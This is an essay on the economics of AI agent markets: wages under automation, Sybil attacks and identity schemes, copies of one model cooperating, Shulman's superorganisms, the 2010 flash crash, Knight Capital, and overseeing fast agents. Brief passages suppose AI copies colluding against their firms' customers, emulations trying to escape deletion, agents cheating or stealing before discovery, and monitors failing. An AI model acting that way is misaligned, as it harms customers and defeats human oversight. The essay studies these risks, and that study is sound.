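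Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, gets a similar result without assuming anything about brains. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work if they have enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. In the simplest version, where the economy needs every kind of work in order to keep growing, total output ends up as

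output = A × (Q + human skill measured in computing power),

where Q is all the computing power in the economy and A is what one unit of it produces. A worker is then worth exactly the computing power that he or she saves. For the bookkeeper, this is six minutes of a copy's time. Because Q keeps growing and the amount of human skill doesn't, the share of income that goes to workers shrinks towards zero.

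Restrepo explains why comparative advantage wouldn't prevent this by giving one half of the work to AI and the other to people. If the AI half grew every year and the human half stayed fixed, the human half would limit total output, so it would be profitable to use computers there too. In the textbook theory of trade, a large enough partner makes both goods and sets their relative price, as the copies of A do.

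#### How much protects human incomes?

Restrepo is more optimistic about the level of wages than about their share of income. He proves that total wages in his model never fall below their level before AI. If a representative one per cent of workers moved into a zone without AI and worked exactly as people did before, they would produce one per cent of the old wage bill. If they had been earning less than that outside the zone, the move would raise total output, but in a competitive economy nobody can raise output just by moving workers around.

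The proof concerns workers as a group, so bookkeepers could lose while nurses gain. It also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would need land and energy, and so would the AI economy, which could outbid them. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of both, and that people own the land just as they own their labour. People do own the land as a group, but this does little to help those who rent.

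Computing power is currently scarce, which protects wages for a while. If chips were so short that a copy rented for $200 an hour, the bookkeeper's hour would be worth $20. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. By those figures, all the computers on Earth could imitate at most 100,000 brains. However, the capacity figure comes from an estimate for early 2023, and an agent can file a tax return without imitating a brain. Scarcity also affects how suddenly wages fall. If chips are the limit, automation spreads gradually and workers have time to move. If chips are plentiful and only the software is missing, the whole trade can lose its premium when one working agent appears, because additional copies cost little.

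In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) doubts that such limits would hold for long. He complains that economists sort everything into labour (people) and capital (equipment), and count AI as capital. He means a future AI that could found and run companies, learn new skills and operate robots after little practice. It would behave much like labour, which doesn't become worthless as the population grows, because newcomers also find new things to do. But it would also be a manufactured product, and these get cheaper as factories make more of them. Byrnes concludes that its price would never settle, because cheaper agents would have more uses, people and agents would build more of them, and they would get cheaper again.

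Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes how wages could crash, for humans as well as AIs, if AI workers multiply much faster than railways and other physical capital. Each additional worker would have less capital to work with and so would add less to output. Trammell and Korinek are more cautious. They agree that full automation of production would greatly raise growth and reduce labour's share of output, but a tiny share of a much larger output could be more or less than people earn now. In their analysis, the outcome for wages depends on natural resources, returns to scale and the direction of technical change.

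Demand for human-made services could also help. Restrepo calls work supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it, and gives hospitality, live performance and crafts as examples. Some of this work may always stay with people, but he argues that it can't pay more than the cost of automating it. In his view, enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch, as with a therapist program that is always available and never tires. This seems right for medicine but doubtful for chess. Software has beaten the best players for decades, yet people still pay to watch human players because they are human. It's unclear how many people could make a living this way, and their customers would also need a source of income.

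The last reply, ownership, is probably the strongest. On Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan summarised the view he shares with Hanson that wages fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike, but humans live well because they own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. If the bookkeeper owned 100 copies that each earned even $1 an hour more than they cost to run, the lost wage wouldn't matter much. Most people own nothing like that, which is why Restrepo suggests a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, both of which would require a government that can tax.

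So people could stay rich, but probably not by working, and this affects their safety as well as their comfort. Restrepo remarks that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in his AI economy "we would not be missed". Agents in such an economy would lose very little if people refused to deal with them, and human owners would depend on courts and police to enforce their property rights.

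### Cheap names

Copying could make reputation work better. A merchant in eleventh-century Cairo knew a distant agent through a few dozen letters. If an AI model has completed ten million deals in thousands of copies, a buyer who meets a new copy already knows a lot about it. The developer also has more to lose from one scandal than any single merchant did. Reputation only works this way if the buyer knows which model it is dealing with and the owner hasn't given this copy different instructions from the rest.

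The danger is that one party can pose as many, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. John Douceur's "The Sybil Attack" (2002) analyses the problem in networks where strangers' computers store files for one another. A user might leave backups on three computers in case one fails, without knowing that all three could be the same machine.

Douceur asked how a computer could check that the others are separate machines. It could send each of them a puzzle that takes an ordinary machine's full capacity to solve in time, but a machine with ten times that capacity can pass as ten. If the puzzles don't all go out at once, even a weak machine can solve them one after another and pass as any number of machines. Asking known members to vouch for strangers doesn't help much, because once enough false members are in, they can vouch for each other. Douceur concluded that without a central authority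 to certify identities, one machine can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the machines are and how well they coordinate.

This result is awkward for anyone who wants cooperation without a central authority. AI agents make it more awkward, because many of the checks websites now use require a little human attention, and someone who runs a thousand agents can supply as much attention as a thousand people. The agents can also buy from one another and leave glowing reviews, so that a single seller appears to a new buyer to have a thousand satisfied customers.

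Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick worked out what cheap names cost honest traders in "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" (2001). With the payoffs in the table above, a trader who cheats an honest partner gets 5 instead of 3. If he can come back under a new name and everyone trusts newcomers, he can do this in every round. To stop him, a new name has to cost something. Cheating gains him 2 now, and a fee F for the next name costs him δF in today's terms, so honesty pays if

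F ≥ 2/δ,

which is about 2.2 when the discount factor is 0.9. Honest newcomers have to pay it too. The fee can also take the form of a period in which older members treat newcomers badly. Friedman and Resnick proved that as long as names are free, no arrangement does substantially better than making newcomers pay their dues.

The fee must also rise with the amount an agent could steal. If an agent could steal $1 million in a single deal, a $100 fee won't deter it, but a $1 million fee would keep out nearly every honest small trader. Friedman and Resnick proposed instead giving each person a single identifier that they cannot replace. A trusted intermediary would issue it, using cryptography so that even the intermediary couldn't tell whose identifier is whose.

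#### What can an identifier verify?

Two kinds of recent proposal develop this idea. One gives agents identifiers. In "IDs for AI Systems" (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed attaching an identifier to each running instance, such as a single chat session, so that anyone dealing with it can look up information about the system, for example its safety certificates or past incidents. In "Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents" (2025), Tobin South and colleagues extended the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another, so that an agent could prove which person had authorised it and what that person allowed it to do.

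The other kind gives identifiers to people. In "Personhood Credentials" (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues describe a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without showing which one. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, so someone banned from a marketplace can't come back a thousand times.

An agent's identifier can show who is responsible for it, which is useful if that person has assets and lives within reach of a court, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will be honest. An owner can change a copy's instructions after it has built a good record, and a model that passed a safety test may behave differently in a situation the test didn't cover. Two identifiers also don't prove that there are two independent traders, unless the issuer has checked who owns the companies behind them.

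A personhood credential proves that a person obtained it, but not who is making the decisions now. The holder may have lent it to an agent or sold it, and a poor person might sell one cheaply. If there are several issuers, one person may hold several credentials. Holders appear under a different pseudonym on every service, which protects their privacy but also hides their bad records. A cheat expelled from one market can therefore start clean at another, like the merchants who could cheat at a small fair and return to a big one.

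These schemes would still help, because they make it harder to create a thousand false traders than one. But they all rely on an issuer that checks people or companies and refuses to register them twice. The issuer doesn't have to tell anyone what to want or what to sell, so Sutton could accept it under the milder reading of his claim. It would still have a lot of power, since a trader without a valid name could hardly trade.

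### When many agents are one party

Even without the deliberate deception of a false-identity attack, a million copies of a trader might not amount to a million independent traders, because they share their errors and perhaps their aims.

The simpler problem is that copies share errors. If 101 people each judge a loan correctly 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. With 101 copies of one equally accurate model, the majority is right only about 60 per cent of the time, because the copies mostly make the same judgement. Copies with the same information also add very little to the scattered knowledge that prices combine in Hayek's account, however many of them bid.

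Copies may also cooperate where people wouldn't. In a one-time deal where two selfish traders would both cheat, two copies in identical positions can expect to make the same choice. Either both are honest and get 3 each, or both cheat and get 1 each, so a copy that takes this into account might choose honesty.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Causal decision theorists hold that an agent should consider only what its choice brings about. They recommend cheating, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's and cheating brings more whatever the other does. Evidential decision theorists think the agent should also consider what its choice indicates about the other copy's. If p is the chance that the other copy chooses the same way, honesty is worth 3p on average and cheating is worth p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Honesty is better if p is above 5/7, or about 71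 per cent. On this view, even imperfect copies should be honest with each other, as long as they stay quite similar.

In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who found the argument for cooperation convincing, tested it on twenty friends. He asked each to play once against all the others, with these same payoffs, and hoped they would see that they were all reasoning alike. Fourteen cheated and got 43 each, while the six who cooperated got 15 each. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have got 57. Twenty copies in the same position would all have made the same choice, so each would have got 57 by cooperating or 19 by cheating.

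Software offers a way around the philosophical dispute. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that if players submit programs that can read each other, a program can cooperate with exact copies of itself and cheat everybody else. Anyone who wants to exploit it has to submit a different program, and then gets cheated, so even a causal decision theorist would submit the cooperative one. This requires each side to reliably see what the other is actually running, which trading partners on the internet can rarely do.

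None of this requires the copies to have the same goal. Two copies that work for rival firms might both see that they would do better by competing less aggressively, at the expense of the firms' customers.

#### Shulman's superorganisms

Carl Shulman took the idea much further in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), arguing that competition would favour groups of copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He called such groups superorganisms, by analogy with ant colonies and the cells of a body. The paper concerns brain emulations, but he made the same argument about intelligent programs in general in the abstract of a talk that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

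Willingness to be deleted has economic value. An owner could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for every short task and delete it afterwards, so that every task is done at peak performance. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times over. The owner could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. An emulation that cared about its survival would try to escape, but members of a superorganism would consent to deletion. If competition has pushed wages down to the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage like this could let superorganisms outbid everyone else.

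Copies change with experience and can come to want different things. To prevent this, Shulman proposes replacing each copy after a short time, before its goals drift, with a fresh one from the same saved state. A government could then staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies that all have the same loyalties. Shulman saw that such a state might enforce a liberal constitution or become a permanent tyranny.

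He also thought copying could help keep agreements. Two hostile powers could send out joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side, and then restore the inspectors to their saved states. The inspectors could report a treaty violation but couldn't take home any other secrets. Human inspectors can't offer that guarantee, so copying could make possible some treaties that people can't safely sign.

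Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that both evolution and human organisations produce strong loyalty on a small scale, as in a body or a team, but much less in a species or a nation. He took this to suggest that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. Shared values also don't guarantee good coordination, since members who agree completely about what they want can still get in each other's way. He also doubted that values sit in a separate part of the mind that stays fixed while the rest adapts.

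Hanson thought that a group relying on brief copies of one mind would innovate less, because the copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Once specialists have adapted to their jobs, there may be no easy way to merge them again. He thought property, contracts and trade could provide most of the same gains. Farmers who belong to no superorganism have long worked hard on their own land because they would otherwise starve. He conceded that workers in an occupation would find it somewhat easier to coordinate if they were all copies of one highly trained emulation.

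Hanson is probably right that nothing pushes these groups to grow until they cover the world. But his examples come from creatures that can't be reset, and resetting is central to Shulman's proposal. Today's AI agents are already reset in much the same way. The developer trains a model once, and thousands of sessions start from the same stored numbers, called weights, which the conversations don't change. So for now copies drift very little, but they have the drawback Hanson named, which is that they don't accumulate what they learn on the job.

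### Sutton's big world

Sutton considers that drawback unacceptable, for a reason that also addresses the worry about sameness. He and Javed propose what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains all the other minds. As Javed told Sequoia Capital, the world's two largest AI systems couldn't fully model each other, because each would be as complex as the other. Any mind must therefore use rough approximations, and it does best when these fit the part of the world it encounters. For example, an assistant has to learn what its own user likes, which no amount of earlier training can teach it.

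If the hypothesis is right, no single mind can know everything, and resetting copies erases the knowledge that made them useful. Sutton expects many minds with a single design, each learning different things from its own experience. Knowledge would then again be scattered among traders, as Hayek described, even if they all began as copies of the same agent.

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that a philosopher and a street porter had been much alike as small children. Their differences came mostly "from habit, custom, and education" after they took up different occupations. He saw different talents as more a result of the division of labour than its cause. Copies of the same trader can therefore still come to gain from trading with each other. If one copy spends a year on shipping and the other on insurance, each will have something to sell the other.

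Smith's porter couldn't copy the philosopher, but if the shipping agent becomes excellent, its owner can run ten thousand copies of it, and so can any rival who obtains the weights. Specialisation among copies may therefore produce many kinds of agent without many independent agents of each kind. This is close to the labour market in Hanson's concession.

What a copy learned could also flow back into the original, and then the differences between them would disappear. Sutton told Patel that an AI with extra computing power could make itself more capable, or it could send a copy to the other side of the planet to learn something and report back. He said he didn't know which would be better, or whether a copy that had learned something very new could rejoin the original.

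Sutton was more certain about the danger. A mind that reads in everything a returning copy knows could also take in viruses or hidden goals. "You can lose your mind this way", he told Patel. If the copy had gone to study Indonesia, the original would want only what it learned there, but it would be adding a large amount of outside data to its own thinking, with no simple way to tell which parts are harmless. He expects security against this to become a major concern.

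If absorbing a copy's knowledge is dangerous, copies have a good reason to stay separate and trade. The original could leave the copy in Indonesia, buy answers from it and check them one at a time, much as a company hires a consultant without putting him on the board. Sutton didn't draw this conclusion in the interview, but it may be the best support in his remarks for his view of markets.

How strong the reason is depends on engineering that nobody has finished. Javed told Sequoia Capital that updating a network on a single new example tends to damage what it has already learned. As he understands it, the company behind the code editor Cursor avoids this by collecting data from a great many users and updating one shared model with all of it. That method is practical now, but it makes everyone's copy the same again. Javed would prefer to teach his own version, without competing with 100,000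 other people over what it learns, and he and Sutton are trying to build agents that can learn this way.

Suppose they succeed. Agents would then have different knowledge, skills and errors, which would solve much of the problem with bad loans. They would also become less predictable to one another. If the chance that two former copies choose alike falls below 71 per cent, the evidential argument for honesty between them fails, and they need reputation and courts as other traders do. Their divergence should also reassure people who fear that copies will act together.

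In Sutton's scheme, experience changes an agent's predictions and smaller goals, but not the reward its designer specified. If each copy pursues its own reward, the copies are potential rivals from the start, just as two hungry people who want the same loaf are rivals. If the reward depends on something they share, such as one company's total profit, they remain allies even after twenty years in different countries. The size of the world has little effect on whether copies are rivals or allies.

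Different owners give copies different goals more reliably than different experiences do. A million copies working for a million people will pursue different errands, and if they are loyal, they will bargain hard over them. But how they do so depends on dispositions that all the copies got from one developer, including how far they will go for an owner and how they treat a fellow copy. A developer that can replace the weights can change those dispositions in every copy overnight. No government has ever had that kind of control over the traders in a market, and Sutton's objections to central authority would fully apply to it.

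## What changes when agents deal faster than people can follow?

A developer who can correct a million copies of an agent overnight must first notice that something is wrong with them. Computer programs have traded with one another on financial markets for decades, and have sometimes caused serious damage within minutes. These programs are much simpler than the agents Sutton has in mind, but they are probably the best available evidence about a market that moves faster than its participants' owners can react.

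### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, the US agencies that regulate futures and shares, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with investors already nervous about Greece's debts, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly this used up the order.

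The economist Donald Marron (2010) pointed out in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* that this rule creates positive feedback. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program aims to sell 900 in the next. If other traders pass contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 20,000, the program aims to sell 1,800, even if no new investor wants to keep any.

Something like this happened in the flash crash. Among the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second and avoid holding large positions. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while trading nearly 140,000 in total. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they then traded 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

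The E-mini fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, according to extracts in Mother Jones (2010). By 2:45:28, buyers' waiting orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. The exchange's computers then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling because their buyers had withdrawn too. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Prices were mostly back to normal by 3:08, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

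The fund company's sale on 6 May took 20 minutes. It had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, when people placed some of the orders by hand and programs that took price and time into account placed the rest.

#### Who caused it?

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official account didn't convince everyone in the industry. The data firm Nanex argued that the fund's program only waited for buyers and never sold at the prices they were already offering. Menkveld and Yueshen later found that about half the program's orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best price available. They suggested that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down.

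In 2015, nearly five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. He had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, to make other traders think prices were about to fall. He pleaded guilty the next year, but how much he contributed to the crash remains disputed.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, studied every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. They counted 16 high-frequency traders among more than 15,000 accounts. These 16 made about a third of all trades by volume before the crash, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Their buying was also related to recent price changes in the same way during the crash as on the calmer days.

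The most worrying finding for a market of AI agents is that the high-frequency traders apparently behaved as they always had, which was harmless until a large enough seller arrived on a bad day for the market. A tester who checked each program separately could have passed them all. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit", and later research mostly supports him.

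### Knight Capital

Two years later, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes through its own mistake. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how.

Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 the firm moved the code that signaled to this function when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old function's on-switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers.

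On 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders and kept sending smaller orders to fill them long after it had done so. It made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, which left Knight with unwanted positions of roughly $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them.

People had several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. One account had a $2 million limit, but trading did not stop automatically when the account passed it. Engineers then tried removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated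 the old function there too and made the losses grow faster.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid a $12 million penalty for violating a rule that requires brokers to control such risks. Knight's parent company had already merged with a competitor, GETCO, in July 2013.

### Does speed make cheating pay?

Neither the fund company nor Knight was trying to cheat anyone. Sutton's claim also depends on whether fast agents would have reason to be honest, and the theory on that question is more encouraging.

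In the earlier example of repeated dealing, honest traders get 3 each, a trader who cheats an honest partner gets 5, and two cheats get 1 each. Suppose that a partner needs k rounds to discover cheating. The cheat gets 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5(1 + δ + … + δᵏ⁻¹) + δᵏ/(1 − δ) = (5 − 4δᵏ)/(1 − δ).

Honesty is worth 3/(1 − δ), so it pays at least as well if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, which gives

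δᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Dealing faster need not make cheating more worthwhile if partners take the same amount of time to notice it. If an agent makes a million deals a day and its partner takes a day to notice cheating, k is a million, but the deals are so close together that δ is almost exactly 1. The term δᵏ is the value today of a deal made k rounds from now, in this case tomorrow. If the agent discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, δᵏ is about 0.9999, whether it makes one deal a day or a million. Cheating would have to stay hidden for about 14 years to be worthwhile.

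Speed by itself doesn't undermine cooperation, because it multiplies both what a cheat can take before being discovered and the honest business the cheat loses afterwards.

Speed can even help, because it lets traders divide a deal into smaller steps. Suppose one agent rents computing power from another for ten hours, for a total of $10. If it pays in advance, it risks losing $10, and if it pays at the end, the seller takes that risk. If it pays a cent every 36 seconds, either agent can stop when the other fails to deliver or pay, having lost little more than a cent. People rarely bother with a thousand payments for one job, but software could make them easily. Splitting a deal doesn't always work, since a buyer who has seen half of a secret may not need the rest.

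#### When the delay is too long

The figure of 14 years assumes that the cheat will still be there to punish, but an agent's account may not last long. If an account is equally likely to close at any moment, punishment deters cheating only if partners discover it within about 70 per cent of the account's average life, even with no other discounting. If discovery takes a day, punishment can deter an agent whose account lasts a month on average, but not one whose account lasts an hour, because that agent is almost certain to have gone before anyone looks. Free names are therefore especially dangerous in a fast market.

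The calculation also assumes that someone always discovers the cheating in the end. If the chance of this is q, the condition becomes

q × δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

If partners discover only four cheats in ten, even discovering those four instantly won't keep a selfish agent honest. Investigators needed almost five years to charge Sarao. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, that delay reduces the discount factor δᵏ only to 0.78, so the chance that they would never charge him probably weakened deterrence more than the delay did.

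An agent may be able to steal money much faster than it can earn it honestly. Suppose it earns $100 a day. Discounted at 5 per cent a year, its future earnings are worth about $750,000 today, or about $35,000 if its account will last only a year on average. An agent that can steal $1 million before anyone notices does better by stealing it, unless its victims can recover the money or a court can take something else from it.

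Thefts of this kind have already happened in cryptocurrency. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed enough money to outvote the other members of a project called Beanstalk, approved a transfer of the project's reserves, and repaid the loan, all in one transaction. The project lost about $182 million before any member could object. Bank transfers are slower, which gives a bank time to freeze the money.

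Fast agents can also stop cooperating by accident. Suppose two honest agents play tit for tat, each copying the other's last move, and one mistakenly records an honest deal as cheating. It retaliates, the other retaliates in the next round, and they keep taking turns cheating each other. Each now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second mistake can leave both cheating all the time, earning 1 point each per round. Merchants who traded by letter would have had time to ask what had happened, but agents making a thousand deals a second could make 600,000 such deals in the ten minutes before their owners noticed.

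### What can people still oversee?

A person who approves every deal slows the agent to human speed and loses most of the benefit of using it. If the agent makes a million deals a day, a person who checks one in a thousand still has 1,000 to read each day, and learns about a problem only after it has happened.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), mostly Google DeepMind researchers, conclude that people will often be unable to oversee such agents in real time and must put safeguards in place beforehand. For instance, an owner can have an agent's software stop once it has spent a set amount in an hour. The rule that Knight violated requires brokers to have much the same safeguard. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, a system for agent purchases in which a buyer can sign instructions with a price limit before the agent starts shopping.

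Limits are easy to set and would have saved Knight most of its money. But people can only write limits for problems they foresee. Knight did have a limit on how far an order's price could be from the market's, but it didn't apply to orders received before the market opened, as the 212 orders were. A cap on each agent also does little to stop a flash crash, because every participant may stay within its limits.

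Another AI system could watch the agents at their own speed. It could catch problems that a fixed limit would miss, but if it is a copy of the agents it watches, it may make the same mistakes they do. Its owner would also have to decide whether it may halt the agents' trading without asking anyone, since having to ask would bring back the delay.

### Bargaining with a faster agent

Speed can also change who benefits from an honest deal. Kirilenko and colleagues found that when high-frequency traders were net buyers in a given second, prices rose in the next and stayed higher for the following 20 seconds. This fits a practice called stale quote sniping. Suppose news raises the value of a share from $10 to $10.05. A slower trader's offer to sell at $10 is still open, and a fast trader accepts it before the slower one can withdraw it. Slower traders who expect this ask everybody for higher prices,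 so ordinary buyers pay more too.

Bargaining theory suggests that slowness can be costly even when neither side has any private information. In Ariel Rubinstein's model from 1982, A and B take turns proposing how to divide $100, whose value shrinks while they wait. Suppose that A needs one hour to make a counteroffer after refusing a proposal, and B needs three. Let a and b be the fractions of the value that remain after A's and B's delays. If x is the share A keeps when A proposes, and y the share B keeps when B proposes, each offers the other just enough to prevent a refusal:

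1 − x = b × y and 1 − y = a × x, so x = (1 − b)/(1 − ab).

If the money loses 1 per cent of its value each hour, a is 0.99 and b is about 0.97, so A keeps about $75. B accepts the other $25 because refusing would mean a three-hour delay. If A were an agent that answered in a second and B a person who answered the next day, A would keep almost all of the money.

Slow people do better in real bargaining than this suggests. A's speed is useless if B has another buyer, or names a final price and stops reading messages until Monday. A day's delay also often matters so little that other things decide the price. But a person who needs a flat by tonight has none of these protections.

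Tomašev and colleagues expect people to have their assistants bargain faster and faster, which they call high-frequency negotiation, after high-frequency trading. Two assistants could try thousands of combinations of price, date and conditions and find a deal that their owners would have missed. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that small advantages could accumulate over so many dealings and widen the gap between people with better and worse agents. They cite an experiment in which more capable assistants got better deals for their users. Skill is a different advantage from speed, but people who can pay for a more capable assistant can probably also pay for a faster one.

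### Trading halts and interval auctions

A simple way to help people catch up is to stop the market. The five-second pause in 2010 was far too short for people to confer, but it let buyers' programs return before more selling could execute. American exchanges also stop all share trading when the S&P 500 falls far enough in a day. They did so four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) reviewed those halts. The limits on a fall in index futures are 7, 13 and 20 per cent during the day, as the law firm Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains.

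Halts also hurt honest traders, since a person who urgently needs to sell can't. If traders expect a halt, they may rush to sell before it begins. Stopping one market also doesn't calm the others. On 24 August 2015, according to the SEC (2015), the E-mini reached its limit and paused from 9:25 to 9:30 a.m. The largest fund that tracks the same index opened 5.2 per cent down at 9:30 and was down 7.8 per cent five minutes later. Good news can cause halts as well. Databento, which sells market data, recorded several automatic pauses in index futures on 9 April 2025, after an announcement that the United States would pause new tariffs.

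*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes changing the market's ordinary pace instead. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, so a trader who is a millionth of a second faster wins. Under the proposal, an exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then hold an auction at a single price. In the example of stale quote sniping, several fast traders would notice the $10 offer within the same interval and have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards $10.05. The slower seller would get most of the gain or have time to withdraw the offer.

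They also studied brief price gaps between the E-mini in Chicago and the matching fund in New York. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical gap's duration fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. Firms spent heavily on faster connections and mostly took the same money from one another. High-frequency negotiation could easily become wasteful in the same way, with every household paying for a faster assistant to keep up with its neighbours.

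Budish, Cramton and Shim told the CFTC in a letter that auctions should also make small flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be available at each price. Waiting a tenth of a second matters very little to most investors. A larger problem is that traders can move to an exchange that doesn't make them wait. The Taiwan Stock Exchange held auctions every few seconds for years, but switched to continuous trading in 2020.

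Auctions held every tenth of a second are also too frequent for people to oversee. They make fast programs compete on price, but a person would need minutes or hours between auctions, and that delay would inconvenience an agent renting computing power. Both halts and auctions also require trades to pass through an exchange, so neither works when two agents bargain privately over the internet.

### A partly separate economy for agents

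Tomašev and colleagues propose deciding in advance how closely agents' markets should connect to everyone else's. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents deal with one another. They classify these economies by whether they are planned or grow spontaneously as people adopt agents, and by how permeable their boundaries are, meaning how much events on one side affect the other.

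| | Nearly sealed boundary | Permeable boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | A test market where agents trade with play money | An agent market whose currency people can exchange for dollars under set limits |
| Spontaneous | Agents deal mostly with each other because dealing with people is impractical | Agents simply join the existing economy |

They think we are heading for a spontaneous, permeable agent economy, where a flash crash among agents could reach people's savings and jobs. One way to reduce permeability is to give agents their own currency. Agents could trade it as fast as they liked, while people supervised the slower exchange between it and ordinary money. A theft or crash would be easier to contain because the agents' currency would have to pass through that exchange before anyone could spend it outside.

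The separate currency could also make bargaining less unequal. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each user the same amount of it to bid in auctions for shared resources such as computing power. They admit that a more capable agent might still bid better with the same budget.

A completely sealed economy would be safe but useless, as they acknowledge, because its agents couldn't book a hotel or buy a machine for anybody. Each useful connection to the outside lets some risk through, and the protection weakens as more of the economy moves inside. If most companies paid their suppliers through agents, a freeze in the agent market would leave those suppliers unpaid, whatever currency the agents used.

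Tomašev and colleagues also stress that no single party controls permeability. Suppose a bank keeps its agents behind a slow, supervised exchange while its rivals let theirs deal directly with customers. The bank loses business and gains little safety, because it is still exposed to a crash that starts with a rival. All the banks might prefer the supervised exchange if everyone used it, but none has reason to go first, so the people who set up the market face a prisoner's dilemma like the one among traders.

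Repeated dealing might solve the problem if there are only a few large banks and each can see what the others do. With thousands of firms in many countries, solving it probably requires a regulator or an agreement between regulators. Tomašev and colleagues think markets and central oversight are compatible and can work at different scales. A regulator that controlled only the boundary would fit the milder reading of Sutton's claim.

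"Distributional AGI Safety", published in December 2025 by Tomašev and several of the same colleagues, extends the proposal. They argue that human-level general ability might first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills, even if no single agent has it. Tests of individual agents could then miss it, just as tests of individual trading programs could have missed the risk of the flash crash. The researchers recommend sealed or partly sealed agent markets with reputation tracking and records that auditors can inspect. Those records would be most useful if auditors could tie each deal to an identity that lasts longer than the audit.

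## Does it matter that AI agents need not die?

Software does not age, so an AI agent could trade under one name for centuries as long as someone pays for its computers. Such an agent has more future business to protect than a person does, and so more reason to deal honestly. It also has more time to get rich, with no old age to pay for and no children to divide its money among. Both effects work through the discount factor, the weight an agent gives to future payoffs, so the patience that makes an agent a reliable partner could also lead it to own nearly all the wealth.

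### A longer future to protect

With the payoffs used earlier, honesty can last only if the discount factor, which includes the chance of a next round, is at least 0.5. Suppose two traders care about the next round as much as this one, so each trader's discount factor is simply the chance of reaching it. For a trader with a 90 per cent chance, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14. For one with a 25 per cent chance, honesty is worth 4 and cheating about 5.3, so that trader cheats.

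Death rarely has this effect in ordinary trade, because a 40-year-old merchant will almost certainly be alive for next week's deal. A long life matters more when one theft is worth years of income. The agent in the earlier example, which earns $100 a day, has about $750,000 to lose if it never stops trading. A person who earns the same and will retire in 20 years has about $470,000 to lose, and one who will retire in a year has about $36,000. A chance to steal $100,000 would tempt only the person about to retire.

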